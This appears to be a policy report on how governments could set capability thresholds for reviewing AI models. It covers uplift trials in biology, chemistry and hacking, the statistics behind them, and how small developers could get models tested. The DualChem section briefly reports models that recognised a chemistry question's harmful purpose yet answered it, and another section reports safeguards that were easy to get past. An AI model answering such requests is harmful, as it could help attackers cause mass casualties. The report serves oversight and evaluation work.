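Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will need, so a computing threshold gives officials early warning. Officials can also check the figure against hardware records. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) advised officials to revise any computing threshold regularly, because more efficient algorithms and chips can reduce the computation needed for the same ability within a few years.

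A fixed computing threshold can miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose efficiency doubles every year (an invented rate). After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU's cut-off, using an eighth of the computation, and the new model would fall well below the cut-off. A computing threshold also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as giving a model better tools or more time to reason. And it can cover a very large model that is bad at every dangerous task.

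Revenue is even less closely related to danger. It shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, which is why California and New York use it to decide who has the heaviest duties. But a company with 30 employees and almost no revenue could adapt an open-weight model into an excellent tool for finding software flaws. Revenue is therefore a sensible basis for deciding how much of the work a developer should do or pay for, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should test the model.

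The White House framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, so whether a model is reviewed depends on how it compares with the leading model. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores within five points of the best score on a fixed hacking test. In January, a model that solves 60 of the 100 tasks is covered because the leading model solves 62. In June, a competitor releases a model that solves 85. The older model is now 25 points behind and exempt, although a criminal can do as much with it as before. Its developer could have avoided review by delaying release until the competitor's model came out.

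A relative line is defensible because the first model to reach a new level of ability is the one that surprises defenders, and evaluators with few staff may want to spend their time on it. The lag before other models catch up also gives defenders time to repair flaws, if they use it, as it does with open models that trail the best closed ones. But a relative line fails if the leading model is closed and well guarded while the model behind it has few safeguards, because the weaker model may then give criminals more help. It can also cover a harmless model if even the leading model is not yet dangerous.

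A threshold based on measured ability avoids these problems because it depends on the harm that officials want to prevent. Its weaknesses are practical. Evaluators can't test a model until it has been trained, good tests are expensive, and a low score may only mean that the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability.

| Trigger | When officials can know it | Dangerous model it may miss | Harmless model it may cover |
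|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | An efficiently trained or specialised model | A large model with no dangerous skills |
| Size or revenue | At any time | A small company's model | A large company's weak model |
| Standing relative to the best model | When competitors' results are available | A capable model that others have overtaken | The best of a weak generation |
| Measured ability | During or after training | A model that evaluators tested badly | A model that does well only on the test |

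Governments can screen models in stages instead of relying on a single trigger. Suppose developers release 200 sizeable models a year, four of them dangerous, and a cheap automated test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. With these invented figures, evaluators would closely study about 23 models a year instead of 200, and would miss a dangerous one about once every five years. The amount of computation used to train a model could serve as an earlier filter, if officials could still call in models below a set threshold, as the European Commission can.

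### From a threat to a number

To set a threshold on a test score, evaluators have to decide what that score means outside the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends starting with the harmful outcome and the actor, including the tools the actor already has. For example, the actor might be a small criminal group whose members can run ready-made hacking tools but can't write their own, and the harm might be a hospital losing its computers for several days. A foreign intelligence agency would need a separate analysis because it employs experts and might gain little from a model that greatly helps beginners.

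Next, evaluators find the steps at which such a group usually fails. Suppose an attack has three steps, the second of which might be turning a newly found flaw into a working attack, and the group's chances of completing them are 90%, 20% and 50%. Its overall chance of success is 9%. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 10%, while one that doubles the chance of completing the second step raises it to 18%. Evaluators should therefore put most of their effort into the second step.

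The evaluators then need safe tasks that stand in for the hard steps. In the hospital example, they could build a practice network with unpublished flaws. The tasks must also be hard enough to distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed biology tests with item response theory, which statistically estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. It found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. An average over a whole benchmark could hide those gains, so a threshold should use the hard tasks.

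IFP estimated that CAISI would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and expected most of its tests to run for many years before needing major updates. The findings by Ellison and colleagues suggest that biology benchmarks will need updating sooner than that, which could raise the cost.

The fourth step is to measure how people like the imagined attackers perform without the model. NIST has pointed out that many evaluations lack this baseline. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses "conventional tools" as the baseline, but evaluators still have to decide whether last year's AI models now count as conventional.

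Evaluators then give the model to similar people and compare the results. The simplest measure is the share of people who succeed, but CSIS also lists changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise. A group that can attack 50 hospitals in the time it once needed for one is far more dangerous, even if its success rate at each hospital stays the same.

Officials still have to decide how much uplift is too much, which experiments cannot determine. Suppose 100 groups attempt such an attack each year and each success causes $5 million of damage. If all of them used the model, an uplift of ten percentage points would mean ten more successful attacks and $50 million more damage a year. Officials who would accept no more than that would set the threshold at ten points.

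Evaluators also need to leave a margin for later improvement. If the danger threshold is a score of ten, and they expect better prompts and tools to add four points during the model's lifetime, review should begin at six.

This calculation is much harder for a biological attack that could kill thousands of people. Even a one-percentage-point rise in the success rate might be unacceptable, but a change that small is hard to detect in a trial. If 5% of people succeed without the model, evaluators would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to estimate a one-point rise to within a point either way. For the worst harms, they therefore have to rely partly on intermediate steps and expert judgment, and set the threshold well below the level they fear.

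### What makes an uplift study trustworthy

The United States has no final official guidance on uplift studies. NIST's November draft, SP 2400-801, is still open for comment, so a trial that a developer runs now may not match the final recommendations.

Researchers outside government have proposed detailed rules of their own. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences:

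- **Statistical conclusion validity** concerns whether the data support the claimed difference. A trial with too few people can easily miss a real effect.
- **Internal validity** concerns whether the model caused the difference. If members of the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, the measured uplift will probably be too small.
- **Construct validity** concerns whether the task measures the intended ability. A written quiz about laboratory work may mostly measure reading.
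- **External validity** concerns whether the result holds for other people, models and settings.

Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, transparency and repeatability. This principle is hard to apply when the task is dangerous, because a full description could help an attacker. Evaluators could publish the design, sample size and analysis plan, and show the tasks only to trusted reviewers.

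Models change much faster than drugs or teaching methods, which makes trials hard to repeat. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about these difficulties and described some emerging solutions, including standard task libraries and test infrastructure that records each version. With shared tasks, a smaller developer could compare its model with earlier ones without designing a trial from scratch. With version records, it would be able to tell whether a new result reflects a better model or a changed test.

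### A result on both sides of the line

Suppose evaluators run the hospital trial with 200 people who have the skills of the imagined criminals, and give the model to half of them, chosen at random. 20 of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 35 of the 100 with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, which is above the 10-point threshold officials have set.

Chance could have produced part of the difference. Evaluators can estimate its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between repeated trials:

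√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27. The model very probably helps, but the trial doesn't clearly show whether its uplift is above or below 10 points. With no other information, the evaluators could put the chance that the true uplift exceeds 10 points at roughly four in five.

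Before the trial, officials should choose the rule that determines whether the model goes to review. A cautious rule would require review unless the whole interval lay below 10, so this model would be reviewed. A lenient rule would require review only if the whole interval lay above 10, so the same model would be released. Under the lenient rule, a developer benefits from running a small, imprecise trial, because a wide interval rarely lies entirely above 10. Under the cautious rule, a developer with a safe model has a reason to pay for a larger trial. This may be unfair to a small company that can't afford one, unless the government helps with the cost.

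The evaluators could also recruit more people. With 400 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 21. Raising the lower end to 10 would take about 600 in each group. They should plan any extension in advance, because a team that adds participants only when it dislikes the result can produce a misleading answer.

In the meantime, the evaluators could look at how far the unsuccessful participants got and whether the model helped at the hard steps. They could also recommend that the developer treat the model as above the threshold for a few weeks, for example by giving access only to known customers. At a minimum, they should report the whole interval, because "15 points, above the threshold" makes the result sound much more certain than it is.

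### DualChem

Question-based tests, such as the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, can help evaluators set a threshold. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote them, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. The questions could come from either an honest researcher or someone planning harm, unlike the openly harmful requests in many safety tests. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. The company keeps the questions out of training data.

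Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose score rose from about 32% to about 48% when they had help from a model.

That is an uplift of about 16 points, but it can't be compared directly with the 10-point threshold in the hospital example. The participants already had chemistry degrees, so the result is little evidence about beginners. They were also only answering questions, and someone who answers correctly may still be unable to carry out a synthesis. Sehwag's announcement gives no margin of error for the rise. To derive a threshold from DualChem, officials would need to know which questions correspond to the hard steps in making a weapon and how much a higher score improves someone's chance of completing them.

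The results on safeguards are more immediately useful because they show that a developer can't assume a model will refuse a dangerous request just because it can identify one. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, and Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying the risk and refusing. Sehwag told FedScoop that researchers would expect more refusals when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but the models did not behave that way. The models' ratings of a question's seriousness also matched the experts' ratings poorly.

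DualChem does not say which score should lead to a review. Scale's executive said that decision belongs to the government.

### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on hands-on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants attempted tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

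The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. The companies' filters for dangerous content were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the result. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the people who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

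Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. By a standard calculation from these counts, the difference is about −1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +7, so the models fell below a 10-point threshold. But the trial's own estimate of the ratio between the two success rates had an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. It therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubled a small chance of success, which may matter a great deal for a rare but catastrophic attack. A threshold in percentage points could lead to the opposite decision from one expressed as a ratio.

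The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it is possible that AI provided no benefit.

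These modest gains are surprising because the same models did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, ranked in the 95th percentile of experts on a virology test, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Several details in the trial's records may explain the gap. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

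AI gives people much more help with work they can do entirely on a computer. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not getting all the help available. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

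Both trials can be right, because a model could make someone much better at planning an experiment but only a little better at carrying it out. The right threshold then depends on whether planning or laboratory work is the imagined attacker's main obstacle. A beginner may struggle most with laboratory work, while a trained biologist may mainly lack specialist knowledge, which a model can supply.

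The laboratory result is still good evidence that a model with a high score on written tests doesn't automatically give beginners practical skills, and evaluators can reuse the study's design. But it can't show that models in December 2026 are safe, because participants used mid-2025 models and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences might remove one of the main obstacles. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

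The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks, which made success easier. But they worked alone for eight weeks, and a determined group might have more time and skill.

### Is a threshold for hacking enough?

The NSA director's classified threshold covers only hacking. Hacking is a practical place to start because evaluators can safely let a model attack a practice network, and a computer can check whether it succeeded. IFP describes Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. The public evidence for a similar jump in hands-on biology is much weaker.

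A hacking threshold may also cover many general-purpose models that are strong in biology, because the most capable models tend to be good at both. But it could miss a model trained mainly on biological data, which might be useless for hacking. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for guidance on which specialised chemical and biological models of this kind need safeguards. Even if a general-purpose model crosses the hacking threshold, the review might not examine its biological capabilities.

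Biology and hacking also differ in the harm they could cause. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that people can engineer and replicate biological threats with commonly available equipment, unlike nuclear or radiological ones. Dario Amodei pointed out in the debate over open weights that defenders need much longer to produce a vaccine than to fix software. Weak evidence of uplift can therefore justify earlier testing in biology than in hacking.

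So a hacking threshold alone is probably not enough. The case for a separate biological test is strong, but there is little evidence for any exact score. IFP says the government still has to determine the level at which open-weight models would pose unacceptable biological risks. Officials could start with a low provisional threshold that leads only to further testing, and raise it if trials show that models near it give little practical help. They could do the same for chemistry, where DualChem already provides a test but no threshold.

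### Evidence that would settle the choice

The quickest way to compare the four triggers would be to apply them to models already released. Evaluators could take 50 models from the past two years, test them on the same hard tasks, and count how many dangerous models each trigger would have missed and how many harmless ones it would have covered. If training computation identified nearly the same models as the tests, it would be hard to improve on, because it costs little to measure and gives early warning. If dangerous models were often efficient or specialised enough to fall below the computing line, governments would have to pay for tests. The case for the relative line would be much stronger if defenders had usually repaired the relevant flaws before weaker models caught up.

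Evaluators also need to know whether cheap benchmarks predict uplift in people. They could test this in one trial with several models whose benchmark scores differ widely. If people using the higher-scoring models consistently did better at the practical task, officials could use the benchmark for most models and keep human trials for those near the threshold. The evidence so far gives reason for doubt, since o3 had an excellent virology score but did not clearly raise the number of people who finished the laboratory work.

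Repeating that trial with the models of late 2026 would be especially valuable. The new trial would need more participants or easier tasks, so that more than one person in 15 succeeded without AI. It should also include a group of trained biologists, because a threshold based only on beginners could miss the people best able to use a model's help.

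## How a smaller developer can get a model tested

A threshold is of little use to a developer who can't find out whether a model crosses it. The largest laboratories can ask the government through their testing agreements. As of early December 2026, other developers seemed to have no public procedure in the United States for requesting a government test of a model's hacking, biological or chemical abilities. A smaller firm can write to officials, join NIST programmes that serve other purposes, run free tests itself or hire a private evaluator.

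### What is open today

CAISI is the obvious place to start, since its mandate makes it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It can sign voluntary agreements with private developers, and the mandate does not limit these to large companies. But in late November, NIST's web page for the centre listed a contact for journalists and no application form, timetable or fee for developers. A small firm can write to the centre, but it will not know who will read the message or how the centre chooses which models to test.

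The June executive order lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model, but the White House set no deadline for the answer and no way to appeal, and the order doesn't name an office to receive the question. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the White House had still not put one department or official in charge of dealing with developers after the August briefing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, shared the lead with the treasury and commerce secretaries. Cairncross's office held the briefing, so it is probably the best place to send an inquiry.

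NIST runs one testing programme that anyone can apply to, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched in July (NIST, 2026). Organisations can supply either a model or a dataset with a task. NIST runs the models on data that it keeps secret, so developers can't train on the answers. A firm applies by email, accepts a participation agreement and joins a queue, which NIST works through in order of arrival "as capacity allows". The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and its first phase will accept very few others.

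The three tests in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* are image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't measure whether a model could help with weapons or hacking. AITE is more useful as a precedent, because it shows that NIST can accept models from organisations it has no relationship with. According to NIST's *AITE FAQs*, the agency protects submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material.

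A firm can also apply to join the NIST AI Consortium, a group that develops ways to measure AI. NIST asks for a letter describing what the firm would contribute, and successful applicants sign a research agreement. The letter should contain no trade secrets, because NIST won't treat it as confidential. NIST expects to review applications about twice a year, which is too slow for a firm with a release next month. Membership gives a firm contact with NIST's measurement staff but does not entitle it to a test.

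Britain's most practical offer to a small firm is Inspect, UK AISI's free, open-source testing framework, which runs on a developer's own computers. The tests available for it include hacking challenges and multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and chemistry. A firm that wants the institute to test a model has to approach the institute, which may not be interested. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wants to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements.

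The Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, which gave American developers a political reason not to approach the institute for part of 2026. The administration has since reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

In the European Union, companies can send written questions about their legal duties to the AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission opened in October 2025. The EU also helps fund facilities where small companies can try out AI products for factories, farms, hospitals and cities. Neither the desk nor these facilities test general-purpose models for national security risks. A small firm's best hope for an independent evaluation is the AI Office's optional support under the Code of Practice.

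Private evaluators can do much of what a government body does, though they generally can't draw on classified knowledge. A firm has to negotiate the price, the form of access and the right to publish with them. An American firm can't learn whether its model is covered from even a thorough private report, because the evaluator doesn't know the classified threshold either.

| Route | Who may apply | What the developer provides | Cost and time | Result |
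|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreement | Private developers, but with no public application procedure | Access to the model, often with safeguards reduced | Not published | Findings for the developer and the government |
| Inquiry under the June order | Any developer, on the order's wording | Not specified | Not specified | An answer on whether the model is covered |
| AITE | Anyone who accepts the rules | A model that works with NIST's interface | No fee mentioned; depends on the queue | Public scores on tasks unrelated to security |
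| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations with something to contribute | Expertise, data, models or facilities | Reviews about twice a year | Membership, without a model test |
| UK AISI's software | Anyone | Nothing | Free apart from computing and staff time | The developer's own scores |
| AI Act Service Desk | Companies with questions about the Act | A written question | Free | Information about legal duties |
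| Private evaluator | Clients the evaluator accepts | Access agreed by contract | Negotiated | A report, public or private |

### Why small firms find testing hard

Nobody seems to have surveyed small developers about what keeps them from being tested, but several obstacles follow from how the tests work.

The hacking benchmark is classified, so a firm without cleared staff could learn that its model is over the threshold but not which ability put it there. Its engineers would then have to guess what to fix. An American company can get cleared facilities only if a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance sponsors it.

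Legal work is also expensive. An agreement has to settle who may see the model, what happens if someone steals it, and whether foreign staff on either side may have access. A large laboratory can negotiate these terms once and reuse them for every model, while a small firm may have only one model to spread the cost over and one lawyer, who has never seen such a contract.

Computing power can be a problem even if the evaluators charge nothing. Suppose they run 300 hacking tasks ten times each, and each attempt uses two million tokens. That makes six billion tokens, or $30,000 at a hypothetical price of $5 per million. If the firm has to run the tests on its own servers during a busy month, it may have less capacity for paying customers. The June order told budget officials to look for grant money for developers of AI tools that find software flaws, but it did not provide money for model evaluations.

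A 30-day review would also take up a third of the cycle for a firm that releases a model every 90 days. Small firms often adapt open-weight models that their competitors can download too, so a month's delay may erase most of their lead.

A small firm may also worry that someone will copy its model's weights, which can be most of what it owns. It can keep them on its own servers and let evaluators send requests over the internet, though this rules out some of the deeper tests. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that Google DeepMind is trying a technical solution, which is to run tests inside cryptographically secure environments where the evaluator can't copy the weights and the developer can't read the questions. This would suit small firms well if it became inexpensive and routine, but a pilot at one of the world's largest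 companies doesn't show that it will.

### Evaluators inside the largest laboratories

Small firms struggle to get any test, while the two best-known laboratories have started to embed outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access much like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

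An embedded evaluator can look at a model during training, when problems are easier to fix. Jake Taylor, who helped establish the American government's AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, compares this to chipmaking, where measuring wafers at every step instead of testing only finished ones shows where a failure occurred. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes the failure to place government teams inside the laboratories as the founders' main mistake. They had neither the money nor the access to do it.

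This arrangement doesn't work well for small developers. Six evaluators would equal 15% of the staff of a 40-person firm, and an organisation like METR would probably learn less there than at Anthropic. The arrangement may even make it harder for smaller developers to get their models tested for a while, because it occupies experienced evaluators. Demand for evaluators will also grow, because the six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

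### Proposals to share evaluators

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal intermediary between developers and auditors. The clearinghouse would oversee auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, help finance new ones through fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to developers.

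Having the clearinghouse assign the work reduces a familiar conflict of interest. An auditor who depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, but an auditor assigned by the clearinghouse won't lose a client over a harsh report. Garcia and Siegel Singh say that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by developers or vendors the developers choose. This fairly describes the position of most small firms, though it overlooks the evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI.

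Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer accredited private auditors to a purely governmental tester, partly because they think Supreme Court decisions such as *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* will weaken neutral technical oversight by government. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Their proposal still relies on a federal clearinghouse, which Congress would have to protect from the same pressure.

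Whether the proposal would help small developers depends on the fees. If every participant paid the same amount, small firms would stay out. If fees rose with revenue, large companies would pay for much of their smaller competitors' testing, and they might not join, since joining is optional. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, pooling money among competitors may also raise antitrust concerns, which independent management of the fund can help address. The plan would also require assessors to have, for example, a record in red-teaming and good internal security, and would set a list of approved methods that could change with the technology.

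A smaller developer could also have its model tested by one of the federally funded research centres that *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* (Liu, 2026) recommends as assessors for the classified review. Liu bases the proposal on FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorise it. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so a small firm couldn't hire one directly, and the Defense Department would have to assign a centre to the firm's model.

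Smaller developers seem to have published few detailed proposals. The ones who spoke to Nolan in August described their worries about the White House framework but did not set out an alternative. The closest to a detailed proposal is an article by Taylor, the chief executive of Axiomatic AI, a much smaller company than the leading laboratories, though the article is about verification in general. Taylor asks CAISSI to publish a set of standard tests alongside the classified ones, and asks federal agencies to require results from the standard tests when they buy AI systems.

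Public tests would help a firm that can't get an appointment with CAISI. But Taylor would start with biodefense, child safety and ways to mark AI-generated material, so the first tests would not cover hacking, the only subject of the June order's threshold. Taylor also argues that publishing a test needn't weaken it, because the cryptographic algorithms that protect federal systems are public. The comparison is imperfect because a test becomes less reliable when models train on its answers, whereas a good cipher stays strong even when everyone knows its design.

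### A process that a small firm could use

Nobody seems to have proposed a complete process for small developers. Several parts of the process described here come from proposals and existing programmes, and the rest are based on the obstacles above. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Time | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-screening with public tests | 1 week | UK AISI's free software and Taylor's public tests |
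| Short inquiry to one office | Reply within 2 weeks | The June order allows the inquiry; the single office and the deadline are inferences |
| Standard agreement | 1 week, while waiting for the reply | NIST's standard agreements for AITE and its consortium; using one for security tests is an inference |
| Tests scaled to risk | Up to 2 weeks | Inference from the limited number of evaluators |
| Written result | 1 week | The order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate"; Taylor suggests what evaluations should report |
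| Chance to contest the result | 2 weeks | Inference; Liu's outside assessors could do the checking |
| Retest after major changes | A few days to start | Inference from how NIST handles changes to cryptographic products |

A hypothetical 40-person firm plans to sell access to a model for finding flaws in industrial software. The firm built the model from an open-weight one, and the model's general ability is near last year's frontier. It is due for release in ten weeks.

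In the first week, two engineers run the public tests. On biology and chemistry, the model scores no higher than the open-weight model it was built from, which anyone can download. On a hacking test with 40 tasks, it solves 26, or 65%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. In this example, the published guidance is for developers to contact the government once a model solves 50% of the tasks, so the firm sends an inquiry.

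The two-page inquiry describes the model, its scores, the tools it will have, the intended customers and the release date. Within ten working days, an official must reply that the model is clearly below the threshold, that it needs a test, or that it is covered. The deadline is the most important part of the process for the firm, because it lets the firm plan around the answer. The review is voluntary, so if no reply comes, the firm may release the model and can show investors that it asked.

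For example, a government official might ask to test a smaller developer's model only for hacking ability, so the government wouldn't run biology or chemistry tests. The firm's lawyer would already have read the standard agreement, which sets out who may use the model, when evaluators must delete their records and what each side may publish. Evaluators would spend two weeks using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. That version would stay on the firm's servers, and a public fund would pay for the computing.

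The evaluators give the model 100 unpublished tasks, and it solves 36. Suppose the classified threshold is 40. Chance could move the score by about nine points in either direction, so the evaluators can't rule out that the model's true ability is above the threshold. Under a cautious rule, they treat the model as covered.

The firm can't see the threshold or the tasks, but it gets an unclassified letter. Taylor wants published evaluations to report what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured, and a letter to a developer could include the same information. This letter also gives the model's version, the tools the evaluators used and the reason for the decision, and it notes that the model did unusually well on tasks resembling old hacking competitions.

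That gives the firm grounds to object. The model's training data included a public archive of such competitions, and the firm sends the evaluators a copy. A second team finds that 14 of the 100 tasks closely match entries in the archive. The model had solved 13 of them, probably with help from memorization. It solved 23 of the other 86 tasks, or 27%, and the whole uncertainty range, about 17% to 36%, is now below the threshold. The officials withdraw their decision in week eight, and the firm releases on time.

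An objection like this should lead to a check of the evidence rather than an automatic retest, because a firm that could keep asking for retests would eventually get a lucky score. The June order creates no right to such a check, so the government could refuse one unless Congress made it a right.

If the second team had confirmed the first result, the firm would have faced a harder choice, because a full 30-day review would have meant missing the release date. The firm might have offered ten days instead or limited the first release to customers it knew. Publishing the weights would have exempted the model from review, under the exemption that Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August. That exemption gives a firm an incentive to publish the weights of a model that has just been found dangerous.

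Three months after release, the firm connects the model to a debugger, a program for examining other software as it runs. The model then completes 34 tasks on the public test, up from 26. Under the process, an increase that large calls for a new inquiry, but correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions would not.

### Whether evaluators could cope

The strongest objection to offering this testing to everyone is that there aren't enough evaluators. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a 2024 report on AI accountability, already described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number available. CAISI's budget is small, and each week it spends on a 40-person firm leaves less time for testing a more capable model from Google or OpenAI.

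Taylor's favourite precedent, NIST's validation programme for cryptographic products, gives some reason for concern here. The programme has run since 1995 under a standard called FIPS 140. Accredited private laboratories test the products and government staff check their reports, much as they might under the clearinghouse proposal. The programme created a market for trustworthy products, but in recent years companies have often waited more than a year for a certificate. Few AI developers would wait that long, and their models would be out of date by then.

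Screening greatly reduces the workload, though. As an invented example, suppose 100 small firms send inquiries in a year and each inquiry takes two staff days. Fifteen models then need a two-week test by three people, and five need a six-week review by six people. The total is about 310 weeks of work, or roughly seven full-time evaluators. If all 100 models received the longer review, the government would need 80 evaluators. A modest team could therefore probably run the process if most models went no further than screening.

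The government would still have to find those seven people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded centre for the Commerce Department, which could recruit more competitively than an ordinary government office. The centre would take years to build. Until then, officials could limit the number of testing places and give them to the models with the most worrying screening results. AITE's first-come, first-served rule would be a poor choice for security tests, since a dangerous model could wait behind a dozen harmless ones.

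### A pass as a seal of approval

A firm that receives a favourable letter will want to show it to customers. "Not a covered frontier model" means only that the model did not cross a hacking threshold on a certain date with certain tools. The firm could easily advertise this as "tested by the US government", and a hospital might conclude that the model gives safe medical advice.

NIST already warns AITE participants that its reports are not endorsements. That warning probably won't reach many customers, so the standard agreement should also restrict how firms can use the result in marketing. The letter could include an expiry date and name the exact model version, which would make misuse easier to spot. Under Taylor's plan for federal purchasing, agencies would require evidence from government tests. A good result would then become valuable, and firms would have more reason to exaggerate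 it or to train their models for the test.

But keeping small firms out doesn't prevent the problem. Customers may already see the large laboratories' models as government-approved, as some smaller developers fear. Admitting small firms would create more letters that could be misused, but it would also remove an advantage that large companies now get from access alone. That seems worthwhile if the letters are narrow and officials enforce the marketing rule.

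### What a trial should measure

CAISSI could try the process with 30 small developers over six months before promising it to anyone else. The simplest measurements are the time from inquiry to reply, the delay to each release, and what each firm spent on staff, lawyers and computing. CAISSI should also ask firms that drop out why they left, since the process may be too expensive for them.

The trial should also check whether self-screening works by testing some models that screened as harmless. Otherwise, evaluators would never discover dangerous models that the screening missed. Even if they tested 20 models that screened as harmless and found none above the threshold, up to 14% of all such models could still be above it, so they should keep testing a random sample after the trial ends.

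A second team could repeat a few evaluations, without knowing what the first had found, to check how reliable the results are. Officials should record how often an objection changed a decision, how many developers fixed something because of a test, and whether any confidential material leaked. A few months later, they could check how the firms describe their results on their websites and in sales documents. They should also count the evaluator hours the trial diverted from testing the most capable models, since CAISI's decision on whether to continue the trial will most likely depend on that number.

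## What tests of open-weight models need to cover

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer fix every copy or control how others alter the model. Evaluators therefore need to test what a determined user could get from an altered version, which may be much more than the published version offers. These tests need to happen before publication, while the developer can still act on the results.

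Chinese developers have recently opened some models to customers before publishing the weights, which gives evaluators a short period to work in. The planned period was eleven days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and eleven days again for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). During such a period, evaluators can use the ordinary service, but they need the developer's help to test retrained versions.

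### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

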